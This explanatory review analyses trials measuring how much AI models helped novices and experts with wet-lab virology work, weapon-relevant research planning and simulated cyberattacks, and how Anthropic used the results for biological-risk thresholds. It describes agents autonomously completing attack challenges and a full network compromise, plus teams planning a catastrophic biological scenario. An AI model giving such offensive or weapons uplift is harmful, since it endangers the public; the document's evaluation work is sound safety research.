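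Hong and colleagues do report a significant difference among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement: 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it (P = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable because people dropped out after random assignment, and access to AI might have affected who stayed. The researchers also tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them and the results were independent, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 would be about 19%.

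Other evidence favours a real effect on this task. The AI group's six-day lead in growing cells was statistically significant (P = 0.02), and its successful members typically needed three attempts instead of four. But these measures come from the same people and cells as the higher success rate, so they do not independently confirm it.

### Why the main comparison is weak

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, also warns in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

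The researchers had expected many more people to finish. Based on pilot work, they assumed completion rates of 18.8% in the control group and 40.4% in the AI group. At those rates, a trial with about 75 people in each group would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The tasks were much harder than the pilot work and the experts consulted had suggested.

With the control group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, doubling the odds of success would raise the rate to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%. At that baseline, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a moderate benefit. It is much stronger evidence against the jump to 40% that the researchers had planned for, which the trial would very probably have detected.

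### Partial progress and the pooled estimate

The AI group led on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. An early lead can therefore carry over to every later step, even if AI helped only at the start.

A statistical model of how far each person got avoids counting the same lead repeatedly. Under this model, the probability that AI helped people progress further was between 81% and 96% for each of the four tasks. Some of the extra progress came from starting sooner. When joining DNA, people with AI first requested materials earlier than the control group, but both groups took about as long to request the correct ones.

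Hong and colleagues also combined the success rates from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from broad assumptions about the likely effect and updates them with the data. The model treats the effects of AI on different tasks as related, so tasks with many successes help to estimate the effect on tasks with few. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of people would succeed without AI, about 14% would succeed with it, with an interval from 7% to 26%. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

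For the core sequence, the same statistical model estimates a ratio of 1.32, although fewer people in the AI group finished it. The AI group's better results on other tasks pull the estimate up. Pooling the tasks is reasonable if AI affects them all similarly, but five tasks are not many to judge that from. The researchers also chose the pooled analysis after low completion rates had weakened their planned one. The result is a useful estimate of the average effect on novices using mid-2025 models, and the researchers caution against treating it as the worst case.

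### Which novices gained more

In the cell-growing task, the effect of AI did not clearly vary with a person's nonverbal reasoning score (P = 0.90), earlier experience of biology (P = 0.27) or earlier experience of AI (P = 0.12). Too few people succeeded at the later tasks to test for such differences there.

The trial's estimate suggests that people with more experience of AI gained less from it in the laboratory, contrary to what one might expect. For each additional standard deviation of experience, the odds ratio for the benefit of having AI was multiplied by an estimated 0.57. The interval runs from 0.28 to 1.16, so more experienced users may have gained much less or slightly more. The trial could have detected only a very strong moderator.

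Reasoning ability did predict who succeeded at growing cells, with or without AI. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.95 times the odds of success in the control group and 1.84 times in the AI group. Only the first figure is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same, and a direct test found no difference between them.

The later tasks also suggest large differences in ability or persistence. In the control group, 14 people succeeded at joining DNA and nine at producing a virus. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, we would expect fewer than two people to manage both, but at least five did. A few people seem to have been good at laboratory work generally, and with so few completions, the results depend a lot on which group those people happened to join.

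Using AI more did not clearly help either. Members of the AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, and their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Each standard deviation increase in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of growing cells successfully, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because participants chose how much to use AI, and some may have used it heavily because they were stuck.

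The participants were also too similar to show how AI affects people with very different backgrounds. All were new to the laboratory, so the results don't show whether a trained biologist would gain more or less than a novice. Those who took the reasoning test scored about 115 on average, compared with a general average of 100, but 26 people never took it because it came at the end of the study.

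### What experts had predicted

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| Forecasters | Median prediction, internet only | Median prediction, with AI |
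|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists overestimated the novices most, perhaps because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is to learn. But 17 virologists are too few to conclude much from.

The trial is clearer evidence against the forecasters' predictions of how many people would finish than against their predictions of AI's relative effect. They expected AI to raise the completion rate by 15 percentage points, but the trial's interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9, so they were clearly wrong to expect that AI would enable many more novices to finish. The ratio of the whole group's two median forecasts is a 2.25-fold uplift, which is within the trial's interval for the core sequence, so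 they could still have been right that AI roughly doubles a small chance of success.

The result slightly changed some forecasters' views on the danger of an outbreak. Before seeing it, the median forecaster put the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median was 0.2%. Twenty-six had lowered their estimate, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it.

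### Hands-on skill and wrong advice

A common explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Written advice may be a poor way to teach these skills. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

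AI seems to have a similar limit for professionals. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report in which Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

Hands-on skill doesn't explain the differences between tasks very well. Growing cells depends heavily on careful technique, yet more than half of the control group learned to do it without a teacher, and the AI group's lead in percentage points was largest on that task. Joining DNA starts with analysis that people can do entirely on a computer, but AI produced no gain in final success. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that AI would raise the success rate by 27 percentage points for joining DNA and 5 points for growing cells. The AI group's success rate was actually 3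 points lower than the control group's for joining DNA and 14 points higher for growing cells.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a later study of the AI group's chats and notebooks, found that one reason for this was that the models had often given wrong advice about which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

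Judging by what people used in their last attempt, only 29 made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. That is a 41% success rate at the physical stage, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. Of the 65 people in the AI group who failed this task, 17 never requested materials, 31 used pieces or a method that could not work, and 17 made workable choices but still failed. Hands-on mistakes are a likely explanation only for the last 17 failures.

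The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who spotted the right choice may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and some of those who chose wrongly would probably have failed anyway. The counts cover only the AI group, so they do not show that the models' advice was worse than what the control group found online. But much of the difficulty came before the physical work, and a more accurate model could help there.

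Poor prompts may have caused some of the bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do. Like the public in the diagnosis trial, novices often don't know which details to include. By contrast, experts usually write the questions in biology benchmarks and use the correct technical terms.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, argues in a post for METR (2026) that such trials may underestimate what a model can do in practice. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use it well, and it may take months for other people to build tools that make it more useful. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Righetti says a photograph might help a model diagnose a failed experiment, but that more data are needed on whether it does. In this trial, people who uploaded more images were no more likely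 to succeed at growing cells.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller study, with closer observation of novices, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein. All ten could use the internet, and five of them could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

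On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had no effect, the AI group would still lead by at least this much about a quarter of the time by chance. After second attempts, four people with AI and three without had completed all three days. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein in samples from three people with AI and two without. Staff helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates do not show what either group could have done without that help.

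The observations were more informative than the counts. In early tests, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that took camera input and answered aloud. Its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. Some volunteers found the voice distracting or had trouble pointing the camera at their work, and most ended up relying on text. The o1 model seemed to fix the problem with nonexistent buttons, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed volunteers down.

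Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like this should focus more on how AI changes what people do and less on whether a difference is statistically significant. Participants vary widely in aptitude and motivation, and a single pass or fail leaves out most of what happens in three days of work. Recording each mistake would show where AI helps, where it misleads people and where developers could add safeguards. The later analysis of the larger trial supports this argument, since the success rates alone did not show how often people had used the wrong pieces of DNA.

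Close observation cannot replace a control group. At Los Alamos, for example, three of the five people without AI got through all the stages within two attempts. Under the proposed rule for choosing a sample size, researchers would use about 100 people with AI to observe a kind of success that happens 1% of the time, but a group of that size has only a 63% chance of including even one such case. They would need about 300 people to raise the chance to 95%.

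The two studies also show how hard it is to choose a task. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend one that almost nobody can complete without AI, because otherwise there is little room for AI to improve the success rate. The core sequence in the larger trial met that condition, but almost nobody completed it with AI either. Splitting the work into stages would help if everyone could attempt each stage, even after failing the one before. The larger trial did this only partly. Participants could work on joining DNA without having grown cells, but they could not try to produce a virus until they had kept cells alive.

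### What newer models might change

Neither laboratory study used a model from 2026. Four leading models came out during the eight-week trial, according to METR, and participants had the last of them for only a few days. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people who were joining DNA, and expect that future trials could find more uplift.

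If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to make workable choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have joined the DNA, instead of 16%. But only 14 people in the group produced a virus, so no more than 18% could have completed the core sequence unless AI also helped more people with that step. Even 18% would be almost three times the control group's rate.

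Most forecasters expected much slower progress. After learning the 2025 results, their median prediction was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They predicted this before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the failures involved choices that could not have worked. Active Site plans to repeat the trial, and a new control group would also show whether novices have become better at this work without AI.

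## Biologists planning research with AI

Many novices in the laboratory trial failed at the planning stage. Trained biologists should plan better, and several studies have tested how much AI helps them plan research on paper. In Anthropic's 2026 trials, biologists wrote better laboratory protocols with a newer model than with older ones, but nobody wrote a complete protocol. Biologists with no specialist knowledge of a crop disease also planned research on it about as well as specialists did. That result comes from only 11 teams, and every team had both the AI and an expert in using it.

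OpenAI and RAND, a US research organisation, published early planning trials in 2024. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and randomly gave half of each group GPT-4. It raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In RAND's trial, small teams spent several weeks planning a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Graders found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The models in both trials are long out of date.

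### The virology protocol trial

Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs, but no background in biological weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The method was already published. Graders checked each protocol at 18 critical points, where any mistake would make the whole procedure fail.

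| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview with scaffolding and no participant | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Another six biologists had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than this control group, but the card's text does not give the control group's average. The drop from 6.6 failures to 4.3 therefore measures the improvement from one model to the next, not the uplift over using only the internet.

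The gain between models is uncertain. Anthropic does not call it statistically significant, and people using Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes than people using the older Opus 4.5. This may be partly because the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three. Still, a one-point difference in the unexpected direction suggests that groups of about ten can differ noticeably for reasons unrelated to the model.

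An average number of failures also gives little idea of how close the protocols came to working. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same as the best one written with Opus 4.6. As a rough illustration, suppose protocols have f failures on average, and each of the 18 points is equally likely to go wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a protocol has no failures is then

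(1 − f/18)^18

On these assumptions, the chance of a flawless protocol is 0.03% with an average of 6.6 failures and 0.7% with an average of 4.3, so the newer model makes one more than twenty times as likely. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, and an average of 1.8 would put the chance at about 15%. The true chances would differ because real mistakes are not independent. Someone who misunderstands the method may get several steps wrong at once. Even a flawless protocol would not guarantee success, because experts also find this laboratory work difficult.

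The five runs without a participant did about as well as the biologists. Each had between three and five critical failures, which placed them between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the people using the same model. On this task, a trained biologist seems to have added little to the model with good scaffolding. The comparison is slightly uneven because the scaffolding gave the model extra tools, but the result resembles those of the diagnosis trials, in which doctors with AI usually did no better than the AI alone.

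### The crop-disease exercise

Anthropic's next exercise tested whether AI can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, describes six biologists with PhDs who each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to make a crop resistant to a hypothetical engineered form of rice blast, a fungal disease. Because the aim was to protect crops, participants could plan advanced research without designing anything harmful.

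Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and two of those were world-leading experts on rice blast or the fungus that causes it. The other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge.

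Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a repeat in September, with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. The strongest generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure and received the highest innovation score of any team.

Frontier Design Group, which ran the September exercise with Anthropic, concluded that AI largely made up for generalists' lack of expertise in this scenario. Specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed small technical problems and could suggest alternatives. For example, they identified a trade-off between resistance genes that act on connected pathways, which the model had not flagged.

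### What 11 teams can show

The June rankings could never have been strong evidence that generalists were better, because only six teams were ranked. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalist teams would still take the top two places by chance in one exercise out of five. Even the most one-sided result, with all three generalist teams ahead of all three specialist teams, would happen by chance one time in 20.

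The September exercise was even smaller. A grader guessing at random which two of the five plans came from specialists would get both right one time in ten. With so few plans, even graders who could recognize a specialist's plan would have had trouble showing it.

These exercises are better evidence against a large advantage for specialists. If specialists with AI nearly always planned better than generalists with AI, the June result would have been very unlikely. The exercises don't rule out a moderate advantage, such as the one Frontier Design Group described.

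Neither exercise shows that AI closed a gap between generalists and specialists, because no team worked without it. The generalists also had PhDs, and even without AI they might have planned this research almost as well as the specialists, given the internet and 16 hours. Researchers who found that AI narrows skill gaps in office work compared people with and without it. Anthropic would have needed specialists and generalists working without AI to make the same comparison.

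In September, seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. This is weak evidence of how much it helped, because the programmers in METR's trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

The scores also depend on experts' judgment of the written plans, since nobody tested whether any of the strategies would protect a crop. These experts knew the field, so they were less likely to be misled by persuasive writing than the graders in the consulting experiment, but a well-written plan can still contain an error that only an experiment would expose.

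### The AI expert on every team

Every team in the crop-disease exercises had an expert in using language models, so the exercises can't show how much these experts contributed. They may have written better prompts, noticed when the model went wrong, or shared the work. A generalist team could have come first because it had a better AI expert or because it had a better biologist, and the scores would look the same either way.

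To separate these effects, researchers would need to test three more conditions: generalists using the model by themselves, AI experts using it without a biologist, and the model running alone. The AI expert would be unnecessary if generalists by themselves did as well as the pairs, and the biologist would be unnecessary if AI experts by themselves did, at least for producing a plan that graders like. Testing the model alone is worthwhile because, in April's protocol trial, the model with scaffolding did about as well as biologists who used the model.

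The pairing also limits which users the result applies to, since a biologist using a chatbot without a partner might do worse. In Anthropic's experience, getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes substantial knowledge of both science and language models, and often repeated attempts. When users steered the model poorly, its performance dropped quickly.

Anthropic used a similar arrangement in another June trial, in which five teams planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but graders who stress-tested the plans found critical gaps in every one. This trial also had no control group working without AI, so the uplift is the participants' own estimate.

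### How much time AI saved

In June, expert graders estimated that the pairs' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI, with an average of 72.5. The pairs took 16 hours with Mythos 5.

The implied speedup depends on whether the estimate counts working days for the pair or for one person. Sixteen hours is two working days, so if a pair would have needed 72.5 days together, AI made them about 36 times as fast. If the estimate refers to one person's work, the pair used four person-days and the speedup is about 18-fold. Across the full range of estimates, the speedup runs from 10-fold to almost 48-fold, depending on the reading.

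There was no control group, so the graders had to estimate how long it would take to produce the same document without AI. Biologists without AI might have written a shorter plan that was just as useful, and some of the detail in the actual plans may have been there only because the model could produce it quickly. Experts can also badly misjudge how AI affects working time, as they did in their forecasts for METR's 2025 trial. Mythos 5 is a far better model than the ones in that trial, and it could have saved the biologists a great deal of time even if the graders' estimates were several times too high, but the estimates are too rough to determine how much.

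### New scenarios for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Frontier Design also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in late September, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Anthropic no longer used the crop disease scenario for this model or for Mythos 5.2, which followed in November. Participants with Mythos 5.2 worked on one scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the Mythos 5.2 system card.

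A team with expertise in bacteriophages wrote the highest-rated report, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports written with it, compared with 8.4 days for those written with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

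The estimate of 15 days is about a fifth of June's 72.5, although the model is newer. The tasks had changed, so comparing these figures does not show whether AI became more or less useful between June and November. The rise from 8.4 days to 15 may be a better guide to improvement, but it could also come from different participants or longer reports.

The low feasibility scores are also a reason to be careful with the time estimates. If a plan is unlikely to work, the time it would have taken to write without the model shouldn't count as time saved on successful research. The teams also reported operational problems, which the system card partly attributes to the software and tools around the model. The same people might have done better using the same model with better software and tools.

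### Did experts get more from the model?

The crop-disease results suggest that specialist knowledge matters little once people have AI, but other observations in the same system cards suggest the opposite. In June, seven chemists with PhDs used Mythos 5 on a planning task and three had only the internet. Anthropic says in summarising its chemical tests that users with more expertise, and more skill at getting good work from the model, gained more capability from it. OpenAI's 2024 trial also estimated a larger gain for biologists than for students, though the difference could be due to chance.

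In the September tests, Anthropic also observed that skilled users, who knew how to challenge the model's advice, caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented citations, but it occasionally misrepresented what a real paper had found, and only someone familiar with the field would notice. Anthropic does not report how many errors each group caught, so the size of the difference is unknown.

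In April, several experts independently concluded that Mythos Preview helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this could be partly an illusion, because people are worse at recognising errors outside their own field. For example, a biologist may be impressed by an engineering answer that an engineer would reject.

Some of these observations are compatible, because a person can write a better plan than someone else and still gain less from AI. Suppose a generalist's plan scores 3 out of 10 without AI and 6 with it, while a specialist's scores 6 without AI and 8 with it. The specialist writes the better plan but gains only two points, compared with the generalist's three. The crop-disease exercises recorded only the scores with AI, so we can't tell from them which group gained more.

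It is also unclear which skills help users catch errors. Someone may doubt an answer because they know the biology, or because they have used language models enough to recognise when one is guessing. On the crop-disease teams, the AI expert could have recognised when the model was guessing, which might help explain why generalists did so well. Generalists working alone would have needed both skills themselves.

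### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Anthropic uses these trials to help decide whether a model has reached either of two capability thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known CB weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage.

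The second threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons and better-equipped users. Under its April definition, a model reached CB-2 if it could significantly help groups such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this definition already applied to many models, because they significantly helped such teams just by making them more productive.

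By June, Anthropic had changed its definition of CB-2. A model now reaches this threshold if it can replace the scarce expertise that limits the development of novel weapons. It must enable a well-resourced team to complete the whole process, from design to use, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the updated threshold among the changes to the company's safety policy.

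The new wording requires different evidence. Researchers have to compare teams with and without AI to find out whether it significantly helps them, but they can test whether AI can replace a specialist by comparing a generalist team that has AI with a specialist team that doesn't. The crop-disease exercise came close to this second comparison, but it gave the specialists AI too, which probably made it harder for the generalists to keep up, unless AI made the specialists' plans worse. The exercise also tested only written plans, while the threshold includes making the weapon and checking that it works.

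The participants in the protocol trial had PhDs, so they were a poor match for CB-1, which concerns people with far less training. If biologists with PhDs can't write a complete protocol with AI, undergraduates probably can't either. But if the biologists had succeeded, that would have been little evidence that undergraduates could. Anthropic finds it hard to be sure whether any model passes CB-1, and it treats its recent models as if they do.

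### How the results entered the decisions

In April, Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview did not reach CB-2. Besides the protocol trial, Anthropic relied on more than a dozen experts who rated the model's help from 0 to 4. A 4 meant rare insights like those a world-leading expert might offer. Anthropic would have treated 4s from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign of CB-2. The median score was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. In a separate trial, ten PhD biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

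The decision on Mythos 5 in June was much less clear. Anthropic called the crop-disease exercise the strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2, and thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5 fell short, because the model rarely produced original ideas and had poor strategic judgement. For example, it sometimes went ahead with a plan after noticing a flaw in it. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive results from short tests, since AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks.

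The evidence did affect the safeguards. Anthropic added filters to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, that pass requests about advanced biology to a weaker model. Only vetted users could apply for access to Mythos 5's full biological capabilities. Anthropic can therefore strengthen safeguards before it decides that a model has reached the threshold.

In September, Anthropic again decided against CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, citing the same weaknesses and two more: the misrepresented papers and a poor sense of how much detail a laboratory plan needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion three weeks later, and Anthropic kept the expanded biological safeguards. For the November models, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the public version has biology safeguards and users must apply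 for access to Mythos.

In one test, models working alone predicted how well RNA sequences would perform an unknown function and designed new ones. Anthropic compared their results with those of 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5.1 matched the best of these people, but Anthropic considers such tests necessary but not sufficient for judging the risk, and relies on human experts for the rest of the assessment.

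An outside commentary, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably does not reach CB-2, but objects that the decision depends too heavily on a few people's judgement. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemistry. Two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a zero. With so few raters, replacing one could change the overall assessment.

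The review also says that Anthropic should have asked an outside organisation to assess the evidence behind the decision, including unpublished evidence. Frontier Design Group helped run the September exercise and independent experts graded it, but neither reviewed the decision as a whole. The review estimates that people in the RNA test had two to ten times the resources given to the model, so the model's score may understate what it can do.

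Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2 but wants Anthropic to say what score would have led it to conclude otherwise. In April, the 0-to-4 ratings from Anthropic's experts had such a cut-off. In the planning exercises, no number of working days or feasibility score automatically counts as reaching the threshold. Mowshowitz doubts that the method would predict a sudden jump in capability, because each new model has so far looked only modestly better than the last.

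## People attempting cyberattacks in test environments

In the laboratory trial, AI could only advise the novices, who had to do the physical work themselves. A cyberattack takes place on computers, so an AI agent that can run commands may be able to do most of it. In a trial using 2025 chatbots, AI gave people no clear advantage in completing simulated attacks. By April 2026, an agent could solve the same challenges in under an hour each, with little guidance.

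### RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps would-be attackers who are not experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 157 people that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Some participants were novices and others were more technical, including people with some background in cybersecurity. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the control group had no AI.

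Participants had eight hours to work on challenges like those in capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, where people look for weaknesses in a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. The tasks formed three attack chains and covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices gain more, and most of their estimates for completing a whole chain were not statistically significant. If the trial had four equal groups of about 39 people, the 13-point difference between the two gains would have a margin of error of about 30 points.

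Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences could be due to chance, and the figures exclude everyone who failed. For example, if AI helped slower people finish who would otherwise have failed, their long times would make the speedup look smaller.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. They advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. Persistence can raise an attacker's chance of success even if their skill stays the same. If attempts are independent, someone with a 5% chance of success on each target has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once across two targets and about a 64% chance across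 20.

They also recommend that researchers focus on bottlenecks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Suppose an attack has four stages, and a person has a 90% chance of passing each of the first three but a 10% chance of passing the last. The chance of completing the attack is about 7%. Perfect help with the first three stages would raise it to only 10%, but raising the last stage to 30% would triple it to 22%. An average over all four stages would not show this difference.

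Refusals slowed some people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages.

### Beginners and trained analysts

A smaller experiment found a clearer benefit for beginners. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), 24 novices and 24 experts reverse engineered software, working out what programs do without their source code. Defenders use this skill to study malicious software, and attackers use it to look for flaws. Each person analysed two programs of similar difficulty and had AI for one of them, chosen at random. The models were from 2024, such as GPT-4o.

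Two researchers scored each person's written explanation from 0 to 8, and each person's rate was that score divided by the minutes they spent. Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, an increase of about 98% based on the unrounded rates. The experts' rate hardly changed, and novices with AI did not differ significantly from experts.

Basque and colleagues report a significant gain for novices and no significant gain for experts, but that does not establish that the two gains differ. They also measure correct points found per unit of time, so a person who finds two in 20 minutes scores the same as one who finds six in an hour, though perhaps only the second understands the program well enough to use what they found.

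The AI correctly named 85% of the pieces of code that implemented standard algorithms, compared with 66% for people. On the other code, it got 57% right and people got 65%. Identifying the standard algorithms would help novices, but many experts would recognise them anyway. Some experts did worse when the AI reported flaws that weren't there.

At NeuroGrid, a three-day capture-the-flag competition, 73% of 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite from the same event. These results can't show whether beginners or experts gain more, because nobody randomised which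 teams used AI and a team's rank partly reflects how well its AI performed.

### From advising a user to acting for one

With a chatbot, the user describes the problem, runs what the model suggests, reports what happened and asks what to do next. An agent does these steps itself. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) examines both arrangements at a 24-hour university competition. Forty-one participants, mostly undergraduates, could use an AI assistant, while the researchers ran agents on the same 17 challenges with the same Claude models.

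Most participants had said they wanted to understand AI-written commands before running them, but they typically sent the output back to the model within 23 seconds and rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. An expert who reviewed some of the chats thought these users were mainly relaying text between the model and the computer. They often left out information the model needed, and inexperienced users could spend a long time on an approach that could not work.

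The best agent ran for about four hours, cost under $100, and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. This was the best of 12 combinations of agent and model, each with up to three attempts per challenge, so a typical agent did worse. With the weakest model, even the best agent software scored only 1,100. But the strongest results came from models that the participants also had, which suggests that the participants failed to draw out much of the models' ability.

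In RAND's follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave the earlier trial's challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

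Both the model and the tool had changed since the first trial, so the follow-up can't show how much of the improvement came from using an agent. It also didn't test novices. The researchers ran Claude Code themselves and inferred that anyone who could install it would get similar results. That is plausible given how little instruction they gave it, but a trial with beginners would show how many can set it up and keep going when something breaks.

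Some agents have also caught up with people on the reverse-engineering task. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the two programs from the study of novices and experts. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 matched the top human group on both, within a margin of one point out of seven. The other six models were less consistent.

### An AI-alone result and what it says about uplift

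AISI has also tested whether a model can attack a whole network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt.

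An AI-alone result like this doesn't measure human uplift, but it is better evidence about uplift than a high quiz score. Suppose novices never complete the attack alone, and an agent completes it 30% of the time no matter who starts it. Any novice who can start the agent then gains 30 percentage points. An expert who could already complete the attack would save time instead, and the difference in skill between the two would hardly affect the outcome.

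The headline success rate also depends on how many attempts are counted. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 97%. The 97% figure matters more to an attacker who can retry freely or try many similar targets. If one failed attempt would alert the defenders, the single-attempt rate is more relevant. Ten attempts don't measure that rate precisely, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

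### What the user still contributes

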